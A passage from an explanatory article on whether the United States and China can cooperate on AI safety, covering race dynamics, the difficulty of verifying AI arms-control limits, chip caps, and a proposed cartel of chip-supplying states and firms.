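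Both states also have to recognise the danger. If Beijing thought the danger was small, it would race anyway, and Washington would then race even if it recognised the danger. In a speech before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could help them agree on how dangerous the technology is, though reassuring results would remove a reason to hold back.

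Two players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma can learn to cooperate if they play repeatedly, because each can punish the other for cheating. This would not work for an AI race if winning once gave a state lasting control, because the loser would have no later chance to punish the winner.

### Why arms control is harder for AI

A state willing to hold back still needs to know whether its rival is doing so. Vaynman and Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart, so inspectors would have to look very closely. Inspectors can count missile silos without learning much else about a base. But to check that a data centre was not training a military model, they might need to see its code and data, which the company and its government would want to keep secret.

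Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also reveal weaknesses that help a rival attack. Iraq had reason to worry about this in the 1990s, when American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this problem has prevented many agreements.

Limiting the total number of chips might avoid some of the difficulty of inspecting software, because inspectors could count the chips instead. But a limit tight enough to constrain military AI would also hold back hospitals, banks and factories, so it would hurt a country much more than giving up some bombers.

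Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of states and firms, a group of suppliers that restricts competition among its members and keeps outsiders from undercutting them. A cartel could suit AI because a few companies control the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Members could refuse to supply anyone who broke the rules, whether the buyer's purpose was civilian or military. Including firms would also bring in the people who know most about what the technology can do.

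Governments have so far come closer to forming an AI cartel against China than one that includes it. In November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, VOA reports. China's foreign ministry repeated its objection to exclusive groups.

For a cartel to include China, Washington would have to share control of a supply chain it now uses to stay ahead, and Beijing would have to accept rules that might preserve the American lead. Members would also be tempted to cheat, just as oil producers often exceed their agreed quotas. No cartel could take back the models that Chinese developers have already published.
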